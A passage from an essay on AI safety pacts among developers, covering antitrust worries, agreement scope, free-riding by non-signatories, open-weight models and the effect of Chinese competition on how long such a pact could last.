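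Anthropic's delay counts somewhat against the view that it only wants a cartel, because a company that seeks higher profits from joint restraint has little to gain by holding back alone. But the delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic could also benefit from good publicity with regulators and investors.

Authorities can at least limit what an agreement covers. Gan suggests distinguishing standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting such standards would be harmless. Public officials could also attend the companies' meetings and publish the decisions made there. To protect small firms, California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A drawback of exempting small developers is that users can download some small models and modify them in ways that leave few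 safeguards.

### Developers outside the agreement

Developers that have not signed an agreement can keep racing while benefiting from others' restraint. Whether a partial agreement is worth having depends on what kind of public good safety is. If it is a linear public good, five of ten developers complying achieves half of what all ten would, but if it is a threshold good that needs every developer, five may achieve nothing.

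Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run, are especially hard to include in these agreements. A government can test a model before publication, but afterwards it cannot recall the copies or make every user observe a waiting period. Rules for these models therefore have to apply before release, in every country where a capable developer works.

Chinese competition limits how long a pact among US companies can last. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model required a wait of 60 to 90 days that delayed progress by its full length, and Chinese developers did not also slow down, two to six waits would use up that lead. During that time, the companies could improve their safeguards, and the US government could offer China a benefit conditional on joining.
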